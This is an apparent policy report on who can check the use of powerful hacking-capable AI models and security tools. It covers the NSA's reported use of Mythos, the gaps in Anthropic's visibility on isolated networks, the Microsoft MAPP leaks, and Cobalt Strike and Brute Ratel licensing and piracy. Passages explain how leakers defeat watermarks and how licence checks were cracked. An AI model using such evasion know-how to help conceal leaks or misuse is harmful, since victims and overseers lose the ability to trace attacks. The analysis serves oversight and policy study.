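### Whether the NSA promised to use Mythos only for defence

The NSA does not appear to have claimed publicly that it uses Mythos only for defence. It may have done so privately, because part of its access seems to have come through Project Glasswing. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts lost access to the model in June, after government export controls forced Anthropic to pull it back. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing.

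Those red teams were testing internal US networks, which is defensive work. But one of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under "prior arrangements". The agency may therefore have had separate agreements for its red teams and its other staff, and neither is public.

Using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks broke a promise if the NSA's only agreement limited it to defence, but not if a separate agreement allowed this use. A separate agreement seems more likely, because a company that sends engineers to help adapt a model presumably knows roughly what the customer wants it for.

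Anthropic's terms for government customers also leave room for such work. According to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its terms for national security use but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Neither ban covers breaking into a foreign government's computers. An ordinary red team in the Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, must confirm that someone with authority over the target approved each test.

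Anthropic publicly presented Glasswing as a way to put a dangerous model in the hands of defenders first, which Small Wars Journal finds hard to reconcile with the company's quiet work for the NSA. Anthropic's chief executive had been more open about the company's wider aims. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI should help democracies "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and that Anthropic had built custom models for national security customers. Anthropic's help to the NSA against China is consistent with that statement, but it might well have surprised someone who had read only about Glasswing.

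The choice of agencies also suggests that defence was not the only consideration. In the spring, the NSA had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and has no offensive mission, did not. However, the reason may have been bureaucratic, since the White House was still negotiating access for government agencies.

Anthropic could say that its terms for some government customers do not limit them to defence. That would correct the impression that the NSA's access is evidence of defensive use, without revealing any operation.

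### What happens to the flaws

When the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the maker, which protects all the program's users, or keep the flaw secret to use against an adversary. Its reported tests of Microsoft's systems could have served either purpose. None of the reports establishes whether the agency told Microsoft about everything it found.

Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several US agencies decide which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. They do not normally publish individual decisions. Flaws kept secret can still leak, as happened in 2017 when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Attackers then used the exploit in WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. If a model finds flaws much faster than people do, the NSA could have many more to disclose or keep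 secret, and more that could leak.

### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

On the most secret networks, a contractor runs the model on computers with no connection to the outside world. The prompts and outputs stay on those computers, so Anthropic cannot keep them for 30 days or have its reviewers read them. Anthropic could supply classifiers to run alongside the model, but only the agency would see what they flagged.

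In a court filing reported by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch". According to AIChief, Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, declared that the company loses all access once Claude is on an isolated government system run by a contractor, and that it cannot push unauthorised updates.

Anthropic made these statements to show that it could not sabotage a military operation. They are reassuring to military commanders, but they also mean that Anthropic would have no independent way to find out if an agency broke its terms.

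The filings concern the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the NSA may have received Mythos differently. In May, Rudd's task force was still working out how to put such models on the most secret networks. In June, some analysts lost access to Mythos 5 soon after the export controls took effect. That suggests somebody outside the agency could cut off part of its access, although the agency may have done so itself to obey an order. If Anthropic or a cloud company was running the model, one of them might have had some record of its use.

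Anthropic does keep some influence, because it could train a model to refuse certain requests, or could decline to supply the next version. The judges who rejected Anthropic's legal challenge to a Pentagon ban on its products saw this as a form of control, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". But training a model to refuse requests does not let Anthropic see what the agency asked for.

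### Who could check instead

Other people could do some of the checking that Anthropic cannot. The table lists the main candidates.

| Possible check | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Which uses the agency agreed to avoid | Anthropic cannot see a breach |
| Anthropic's engineers at the agency | How some staff use the model from day to day | Secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling the company |
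| Inspector general | Whether the logs match the agency's legal authority and internal approvals | Most findings about operations stay secret |
| Congressional intelligence committees | What the agency uses the model for, and under which laws | They depend heavily on what the agency tells them |

The agency's inspector general, who investigates it from within, comes closest to replacing a provider's reviewer. An investigator with the right clearance could sample prompts, identify the target of each, and look for the order that authorised the work. The agency would have to keep complete logs, and Anthropic could ask for this in a contract without seeing the logs itself.

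Embedded engineers are a poor substitute. Their job is to make the model useful, and anyone who reported a customer's secrets to colleagues at Anthropic could be prosecuted. Their presence also makes Anthropic less independent, because it would be judging work its own staff had helped with.

Congress has the authority to ask about operations, but an episode in June shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The official cited by The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood, and that this was a red-team exercise on internal networks. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also reports an official's statement that a test, not an outside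 breach, revealed the flaws.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a red team might well have broken into most of the systems it tried. Still, another official disputed what a senator understood after being briefed by the director. A committee that receives briefings but no logs would struggle to settle such a disagreement.

### How the Pentagon answered a supplier's conditions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier insists on limits. Pentagon officials told the New York Times that Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which months of negotiation reduced to two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused.

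On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, but argues that Hegseth used a law meant to counter sabotage by hostile actors to punish the company for its position in a negotiation.

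One of the department's reasons is directly relevant to checking. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link this to the contractor Palantir and the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

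Whatever the executive actually said, the government later used a supplier's question about a customer's conduct as evidence against the supplier. Other companies have probably noticed. A provider that fears losing its government contracts has good reason not to ask such questions, even if its terms allow it to.

Courts have split over the designations. In August, Judge Lin in California set aside the one that rested on a narrower law. SiliconANGLE quotes her as writing that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that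 any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

The Pentagon did accept safety clauses that OpenAI added to its own Pentagon deal after public criticism, according to Tom's Hardware. The NSA was also able to use Mythos despite the ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that deliveries to the agency were exempt. A recently departed official told the New York Times that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

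A supplier with the strongest model therefore has some bargaining power, but that power may not last. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators swap one company's model for another's.

### The June memorandum and executive order

President Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Providers normally respond to misuse by suspending the customer, so the memorandum takes away their main sanction.

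The memorandum does not explicitly forbid contractual limits on use, nor does it prohibit monitoring. But agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include testing. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. The NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos would fit such an exception, though no report says the agency has one.

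The memorandum leaves responsibility for lawful use with commanders and agency heads. It forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance, but its public text does not mention hacking foreign networks. A classified annex may do so. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

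Trump also signed an executive order on advanced models around the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, it asks companies to offer their leading models to the government for 30 days before giving them to anyone else. The Decoder says the order is for voluntary safety testing and that Anthropic viewed it favourably. Early testing could help protect the public, but if the NSA were among the testers, it would also have a month to look for flaws before the makers of the affected software could use the same model to find them.

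### Whether a supplier should supervise a state

Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. The best version of his argument is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and that courts and Congress can restrain an agency under laws that apply to everyone. To judge whether an operation was acceptable, Anthropic's staff would need to know its target and purpose. Foreign spies would then have an obvious reason to go after them, and outsiders have already reached Mythos through a vendor.

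A military customer also needs to know that its tools will keep working. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Novotny thinks existing military rules, including those that protect hospitals and schools, already govern what a model may attack.

The opposing argument starts from the secrecy of the work. A company may notice a break-in and complain, but a foreign ministry cannot complain about one it never detects, and an American whose messages the agency collected along the way is unlikely to find out. Agencies can also rely on secret interpretations of the law. If an agency keeps a flaw in common software secret, it leaves its own country's hospitals exposed along with its adversary's ministries. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating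 AI* (Toh, 2026) also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, as well as public releases.

Hegseth's argument is strong against giving a supplier a veto over operations, but much weaker against checks by people outside the chain of command who have security clearances and answer to the public, such as inspectors general and congressional committees. These overseers would not have to reveal targets to a company, and they could not switch anything off during a war. But the memorandum reduces what a supplier can do without giving them a new role.

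### Other governments

Any government with a lawful intelligence service could make Hegseth's argument. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute. Like the NSA, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, spies on foreign networks and also works on defence, advising British organisations through its National Cyber Security Centre. There appear to be no public reports that GCHQ, or any other government agency outside the United States, has used Mythos for attacks. This is only weak evidence that none has, given how little the NSA has disclosed about its own use.

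Foreign agencies also depend on the US government for access. In June it barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed Mythos, from using the model. It lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. An allied government with access therefore has to trust both Anthropic's choice of customers and the United States, whose spies may be keeping secret some flaws in software that the ally uses.

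## Microsoft's early warnings to security firms, and the leaks

Since 2008, Microsoft has told outside security companies about flaws in its software before it releases the patches, on condition that they use the information only to protect customers. This arrangement, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), depends on much the same promise as Project Glasswing and has a far longer record. Microsoft publicly blamed one partner for a leak in 2012. It investigated partners again after two much larger attacks, in 2021 and 2025, but does not appear to have named a culprit for either.

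The programme exists because a patch helps attackers as well as customers. Microsoft releases most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012) explains that antivirus and network-security firms had to make the same comparison, in a race with attackers, to protect customers who had not yet installed the patch. With advance notice, these firms can have their protection ready when the patch is released.

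A partner receives a technical description of each flaw, steps for recognising a malicious file or message, and sometimes a proof of concept. An antivirus company can use the proof of concept to check that its product blocks the attack, but it would also give an attacker a good start on writing an exploit.

### Who gets in, and how early they hear

Microsoft's current rules require a partner to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, show that it can keep the data safe, and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Microsoft excludes companies that make or sell attack tools, including penetration-testing tools. Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy that exclusion because their intended customers include penetration testers.

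The rule is fairly easy to apply to a company's products, but a company can also do offensive work that it does not advertise. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) cites experts who say that Chinese security firms differ in their willingness to take part in offensive hacking, and discusses Qi An Xin, a MAPP partner, in that context. Microsoft's contract forbids partners from taking part in attacks, but Microsoft can enforce this ban only if it learns that a partner has broken it.

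Partners hear about flaws at different times, depending on their tier.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly patches | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, with general information only | Partners with a legal duty to disclose flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New partners without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

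More notice gives defenders time to build and test their protection, but it also makes a leak more damaging because customers must wait longer for a patch. According to Security Conversations, much of the criticism of MAPP concerns the Validate tier, whose members can receive exploit code before customers have a fix. The security specialist Katie Moussouris has suggested returning to the original 24 hours' notice for all members.

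After each release, partners send Microsoft two reports. The first, due after 10 days, gives feedback on the information they received. The second, due after 30 days, lists the flaws they built protections for and includes data on how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that do not meet its requirements.

These reports are better evidence than anything Anthropic has published about Glasswing, because they link particular flaws to particular defensive work. They would reveal if a company had joined only to collect flaws and did no defensive work. But a company could do that work and also leak without it showing in the reports, and the same is true of Glasswing's survey figures.

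### The 2012 leak

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Two days later, code that could crash unpatched machines was circulating. A skilled attacker might have written it that quickly by studying the patch, so the speed was only weak evidence of a leak.

The file was much better evidence. The Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma had found the flaw in May 2011 and sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to software makers. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* reports that he found his code in the leaked program, along with the text "MSRC11678", apparently a case number from Microsoft's security team. Somebody had compiled the program in November 2011, three months after Microsoft learned of the flaw. Auriemma concluded that Microsoft had written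 it for internal tests, and that either a MAPP partner or a Microsoft employee had leaked it.

Microsoft soon confirmed part of this when Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what the company had sent to partners. In early May, about seven weeks after the leak, Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* (2012) that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of network-security products, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and been removed from the programme.

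This is the most certain of the three cases, because Microsoft reached a definite finding and the leaked file supports at least part of it, since the file pointed to Microsoft's own material. If every partner had received the same version, the file could not have pointed to DPTech, so Microsoft must have had other evidence. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* (2012), Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the firm had done. Microsoft said it had strengthened its controls but did not describe how.

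### The Exchange attacks of 2021

In early January 2021, attackers were exploiting unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. The attacks were few and careful until around 28 February, when a second, much larger wave began. Microsoft released its patch on 2 March, a week earlier than planned, but the campaign compromised more than 60,000 email systems worldwide.

Microsoft had told some MAPP partners about the flaws shortly before the second wave. Bloomberg's sources said this happened around 18 February, according to an article republished by TechCentral. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Microsoft sent a notice on 23 February that included a proof of concept. Investigators at security companies told the Journal that some tools in the second wave resembled Microsoft's code, according to Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC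 code*.

A MAPP leak cannot explain the January attacks, which began before partners knew about the flaws. It could explain why a quiet campaign became a mass one, but there is a simpler possible explanation. *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the researcher Nick Weaver, who notes that the attackers may just have guessed that a patch was coming. They would then have had good reason to use their exploits as widely as possible before the patch made them less useful.

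The similar code is stronger evidence than the timing, because a lucky guess would explain the timing but not the code. Any two programs that exploit the same flaw have to do some of the same things, so the weight of this evidence depends on details that investigators do not appear to have published.

Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Four partners told Bloomberg they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity. Some did so without being asked. Gizmodo quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying there were "no indications" of a leak from inside the company. More than four years later, Bloomberg still described the Chinese partners only as suspects.

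Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft was considering changes such as moving members out of the top tier and sharing less with companies close to certain governments. Microsoft does not appear to have announced any such change until after the next attack.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Microsoft notified partners of flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. It saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July and released patches the next day, but the attackers got around the patches. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The Chinese government denied involvement.

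Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought the attackers must have had inside information, because their method worked against a patch that Microsoft had not yet released. "A leak happened here somewhere," he said, in a Register report quoted by Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*. He told Reuters that the most likely source was a MAPP member.

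He may well be right, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft SharePoint Compromise Pinned on Potential Leak* reports that the flaw had been known since May. Attackers who started on a random day between mid-May and 8 July would have had about a one in four chance (14 days out of 54) of starting after the first notice to partners. The real attackers' success against the patch is harder to explain as a coincidence, but if they had independently found a broader version of the flaw, they might have got past a narrow patch without seeing it.

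That same month, before it had publicly attributed the leak to anyone, Microsoft reduced what it shares with some partners. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that companies in countries with mandatory reporting to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patches. The current rules allow these companies the description six hours before the patches.

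In August, a Microsoft spokesperson said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Nothing in the company's statements supports Windows Central's claim that Microsoft had "evidently" found leakers.

Restricting a whole group of companies on suspicion is unfair to the honest ones, but Microsoft had little choice if it wanted to act quickly, because its previous inquiry had produced no public answer. Childs called the change positive, "if a bit late".

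### How to trace a leak, and why proof is rare

The three investigations used two kinds of evidence, the code and the dates. Microsoft can make both more informative by treating partners differently.

Microsoft can give each partner a slightly different file. Suppose a proof of concept contains seven harmless details, such as the name of a variable or the order of two steps, and each detail can take either of two forms. That makes 128 possible versions, more than enough for the 81 partners MAPP had in 2021. If a copy turned up on a hacking forum, Microsoft could use those details to identify the partner that had received it. Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft had used such watermarks before, though it was unclear whether the February 2021 files contained any. Some sellers of hacking tools also mark licensed copies to trace leaks.

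Differences in timing can also rule partners out. If attacks begin three days before a patch, partners that get 24 hours' notice cannot be the source.

Both methods are easy to defeat. A leaker can avoid passing on the watermark by describing the flaw in words or writing new code. Writing new code has become easier. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, published in November 2026, warns that an attacker can now turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours. Two partners working together could also compare their files and change every detail that differs.

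Even a perfect match shows only which partner's copy leaked, not how. An intruder may have stolen it from the partner's network, or an employee may have sold it without the company's knowledge. Microsoft would need the partner's internal records to find out, and the partner decides what to hand over. Publishing the proof would show future leakers what to avoid, which may be why Microsoft never explained how it caught DPTech.

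### When the law requires a partner to tell

A partner can also break its promise because its government requires it to. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required software and hardware suppliers to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Suppliers that fail to do so face fines of up to 500,000 yuan, according to *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues.

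*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry must share the reports with China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents. The centre's partners with access to the reports include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that hacks foreign networks. Separately, 151 Chinese security companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year to a database run by the intelligence service.

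It is less clear whether the two-day rule covers a flaw in Windows that a Chinese company learns about from Microsoft. Garrigues and Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describe a duty that mainly covers suppliers' own products. Cary and Del Rosso think it extends to products a company uses, and one case suggests officials agree. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported a flaw in Log4j, an open-source tool made by others. The legal basis for the suspension is uncertain.

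If the wider reading is correct, a Chinese antivirus company that hears about a flaw five days before the patch must tell the ministry within two days, at least three days before the patch, or break Chinese law. Vetting would not reveal a problem if the company fully intends to keep Microsoft's secrets. With six hours' notice, the two-day deadline falls after the patch is public, so the company can obey the law and keep its promise to Microsoft. Officials could still press it to report at once, but they would get only a general description and a few hours to use it.

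The 2012 leak and the Exchange attacks came before the rules took effect, so the rules cannot explain them. An older Chinese law already required companies to help with national security investigations. The problem also extends beyond China. A former MAPP member told Bloomberg that many partners probably had at least informal ties to their home countries' security services.

Microsoft could avoid the risk by expelling every such company, but Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Bloomberg that Microsoft also uses the programme to its own advantage, and partners in China can report attacks that it might otherwise miss. Microsoft's partner list still includes Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies. Under Anthropic's October terms, the risk of such compulsion could be a reason to refuse an applicant, whereas Microsoft admits these companies but gives them less information.

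### Why a model provider is better placed

Microsoft cannot see who opens a file it has sent or what they build with it. A partner can use its own computers to build an attack from the file. A customer that wants a restricted model's help building an attack has to send requests to the model, which usually runs on servers operated by the provider or a cloud company. The provider can therefore sometimes catch misuse before anyone is attacked, whereas Microsoft has had to investigate after the damage was done.

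That advantage ends when a finding leaves the model. If a customer copies out an exploit and sells it, the provider is in Microsoft's position, with a suspicious attack and a list of organisations that might be responsible. The provider does have one extra way to trace the exploit. If it still has the original output, it could search its stored outputs for code like the attacker's, even if it hadn't marked anything in advance.

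Such a search is possible only while the outputs are still stored. Microsoft took about seven weeks to name DPTech, longer than Anthropic's usual 30-day retention period.

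## Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel: hacking tools sold to vetted buyers

Microsoft keeps the makers of attack tools out of MAPP, but those companies have much the same problem with their own customers. Cobalt Strike, developed in 2012, and the newer Brute Ratel are programs that imitate an intruder's activity. A penetration tester who already has a foothold in a client's network uses them to control machines, move from one to the next and find out whether the client's defenders notice. The makers sell only to buyers they have screened, but criminals and state hackers have still used both programs.

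Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, tries to make it closely resemble the malware it imitates. Chetan Nayak, a former tester at the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike, gave Brute Ratel features for evading security software. As with an exploit, nobody can tell from either program alone whether its use is authorised.

### How the sellers screen buyers

Fortra assesses every order and every request for a trial copy. It considers where the buyer is and whether they have a plausible use for the product, and it checks foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties. Certain customers must also sign a statement of the permitted uses. Fortra reports all export sales to the US government.

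Asking about plausible use once led a vendor to refuse a request that would have passed an identity check. Strategic Cyber LLC, which created Cobalt Strike and later became part of Fortra, received a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from a government email address. The company did not doubt the department's identity but could not see why it would need the product, so it refused. A few days later, a follow-up message in strange English arrived from a sender named "Minolta Copier". Staff concluded that someone had hacked the department, and phoned to warn it about its printer.

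Nayak's checks were simpler. The Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel* describes how his team verified a buyer's work history, business email address and web domain, then accepted payment only by bank transfer. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, relies partly on a high price and a minimum number of users to deter everyone except established red teams. It also does not let prospective buyers run trials on their own machines, because trial copies are a likely source of leaks.

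This mainly answers the first of the three questions, who is using the tool. Cobalt Strike runs on the customer's computers and, according to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, contacts the company only for updates. Fortra cannot see which systems a customer attacks, whether their owners agreed, or what the customer takes from them.

### What the customer number proves

Fortra can trace some misuse afterwards. Each licensed copy of Cobalt Strike writes a customer number into the payloads it generates, which are the programs that run on a target's machine. If investigators recover a payload after a break-in, Fortra can match the number to a licence.

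A match is a good reason to question the customer, but like a watermark on a MAPP file, it shows only whose copy was involved, not who used it. It also doesn't show whether the target's owner had agreed to a test. An attacker could even insert an honest firm's watermark number. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, from the security company Hunt.io, warns that such markings are easy to spoof.

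The victim of a break-in cannot look up the number either, because Fortra generally gives out customer information only in response to a subpoena, court order or other valid legal process. This protects honest testers and their clients, but a hospital that finds a marked payload on its server has to involve the police or a court to learn whose licence produced it.

Cobalt Strike payloads carry a number that should be unique to each installation, but pirates usually overwrite it. In *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, Hu (2022) analysed more than 128,000 payloads that he and his colleagues at the security firm NCC Group had collected from over 24,000 servers. Pirated copies tend to share a fixed value, so the same number appears on many unrelated servers. Hu considers a payload most likely malicious if it has one of the 50 most common numbers. The number is probably more useful for recognising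 pirated copies than for finding out which customer they came from.

Hu also found what looks like a second, hidden marking. Fortra's licence server appears to give each installation a release-notes file with a slightly different pattern of spaces, and the software puts a fingerprint of that file into its payloads. The fingerprint was blank or missing in some pirated copies, so some pirates had apparently found this marking too.

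Fortra tells customers how to get a different number for each of their servers, so that outsiders cannot link the servers. Honest red teams need this because a test is of little use if the client's defenders recognise the testers. It would also hide the fact that several attacks came from one dishonest customer from everyone except, presumably, Fortra.

### Buyers who passed the checks

In 2021 the ransomware group Conti spent $60,000 to get a valid Cobalt Strike licence. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site, found the purchase in the group's leaked internal chats. About half the money appears to have paid for the licence. The other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti.

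Screening doubled the price of the licence for Conti. An increase that large may discourage a small criminal group, but Conti took in at least $180 million that year, and the purchase cost about 0.03% of that. Conti presumably paid for a valid copy because it came with updates and lacked the markings that identify pirated copies.

In July 2022, SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* relayed BleepingComputer reports that attackers had obtained Brute Ratel in two ways. Former Conti members had set up fake American companies to pass Nayak's checks, and a disgruntled employee of a real customer had leaked a licence. Nayak traced the leaked licence to the customer from the payloads and revoked it.

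The employee's case is the best evidence that a licence marking can work. The marking led Nayak to the right customer, although that customer had apparently done nothing wrong. If the customer were a sham company, Nayak could use the marking to identify it and cancel its licence, but the owners could register another company and apply again.

Anthropic requires small testing firms to show that they have been registered for at least a year, have certified testers and have done this work before. These checks would probably stop a company that criminals set up last month, but they would do much less to stop a real testing firm from secretly buying access for someone else, as Conti's helper did.

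### Cracked copies

Most criminals never faced the sellers' checks. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, attackers had favoured pirated and unlicensed versions of Cobalt Strike since the mid-2010s. Many are cracked copies, with the licence check disabled. Thomas's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* dates one important leak to November 2020, when the source code of Cobalt Strike 4.0 appeared on GitHub. Ransomware groups and state hackers then adopted the tool widely.

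On 13 September 2022, somebody uploaded a valid copy of Brute Ratel version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, a site where security workers share and scan suspicious files. A Russian-speaking group called Molecules disabled its licence check, and the cracked version soon spread through the main criminal forums. Until then Nayak had been able to revoke the licences of malicious customers, but revoking a licence had no effect on a copy that no longer checked for one.

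Nayak at first blamed a rival firm, wrongly according to *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022). He also changed the software. According to the Brute Ratel blog, version 2.0 links each licence to one computer, and moving the licence to another computer deactivates it on the first. From version 1.8 on, Nayak stopped publishing detailed release notes because security companies were using them to detect the tool. That may well suit his customers, but it also makes stolen copies harder for defenders to detect.

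The leak did not make Brute Ratel the next Cobalt Strike, though many people had expected it to. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher examined detections by the security company Sophos between September 2022 and March 2023, excluding tests and simulations, and found fewer than 20 of Brute Ratel and thousands of Cobalt Strike.

Nayak's changes may have helped, but Gallagher also gives other explanations. Free copies of Cobalt Strike still worked well enough for most attackers. The leak had also given security companies a copy of Brute Ratel to study, and they quickly improved their products' defences against it. Newer versions were still on sale in criminal markets for around $4,000, $1,000 more than Nayak charged, so somebody was evidently still getting past his controls.

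### Taking down the servers

Fortra cannot recall a cracked copy, but anyone using one still needs a server on the internet to control the infected machines, so Fortra targeted the servers. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (April 2023) announced the campaign, which Fortra ran with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share threat information.

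The campaign relied on an order that a federal court in the Eastern District of New York had issued in March. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the order allowed the three organisations to notify internet providers and national emergency response teams, which then helped take the servers offline. The attackers lost contact with the computers they had infected, at least until they set up replacements for the servers.

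Police carried out a larger operation, called Morpheus, between 24 and 28 June 2024. The National Crime Agency led it, with forces from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. They flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week. The investigation had begun in 2021, and Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) mentions more than 40 coordination meetings. A criminal who still had the software could rent another server in much less time than the operation took to prepare.

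In March 2025, Fortra reported in *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between detecting an unauthorised copy and taking it down had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

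The 80% figure is encouraging, but it comes from the seller, Fortra, which did not publish the starting number or its method of counting. It also covers only copies that somebody observed. Hu's scans missed servers whose operators had hidden them properly, and attackers under pressure have good reason to hide theirs. The Record's headline described the figure as a fall in malicious use, but the number of copies does not measure use, because a single copy can serve one attack or many.

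Fortra does not appear to have published a later count, but other companies' data suggest that Cobalt Strike is still common. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that it accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for offensive security tools in 2024. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* reports that Cobalt Strike remained dominant among such tools in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Recorded Future (2026) lists its payload among the malware most often associated with activity after a break-in. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an almost two-month intrusion in which the attackers used both Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel.

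These findings are consistent with Fortra's, because a tool can keep the largest share of a shrinking total, and a count of servers may include some that belong to paying customers. The campaign probably reduced piracy a great deal, but this came more than ten years after the product's release, when ransomware groups had already used it in many serious attacks.

### Cutting off a customer

In December 2026 Fortra revoked every current Cobalt Strike licence key after a security incident. *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company also took its download server offline and hired outside investigators. By 8 December Fortra had not explained what role AI had played in the incident, what the attackers had reached or why it was replacing all the keys. It had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised customer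 information.

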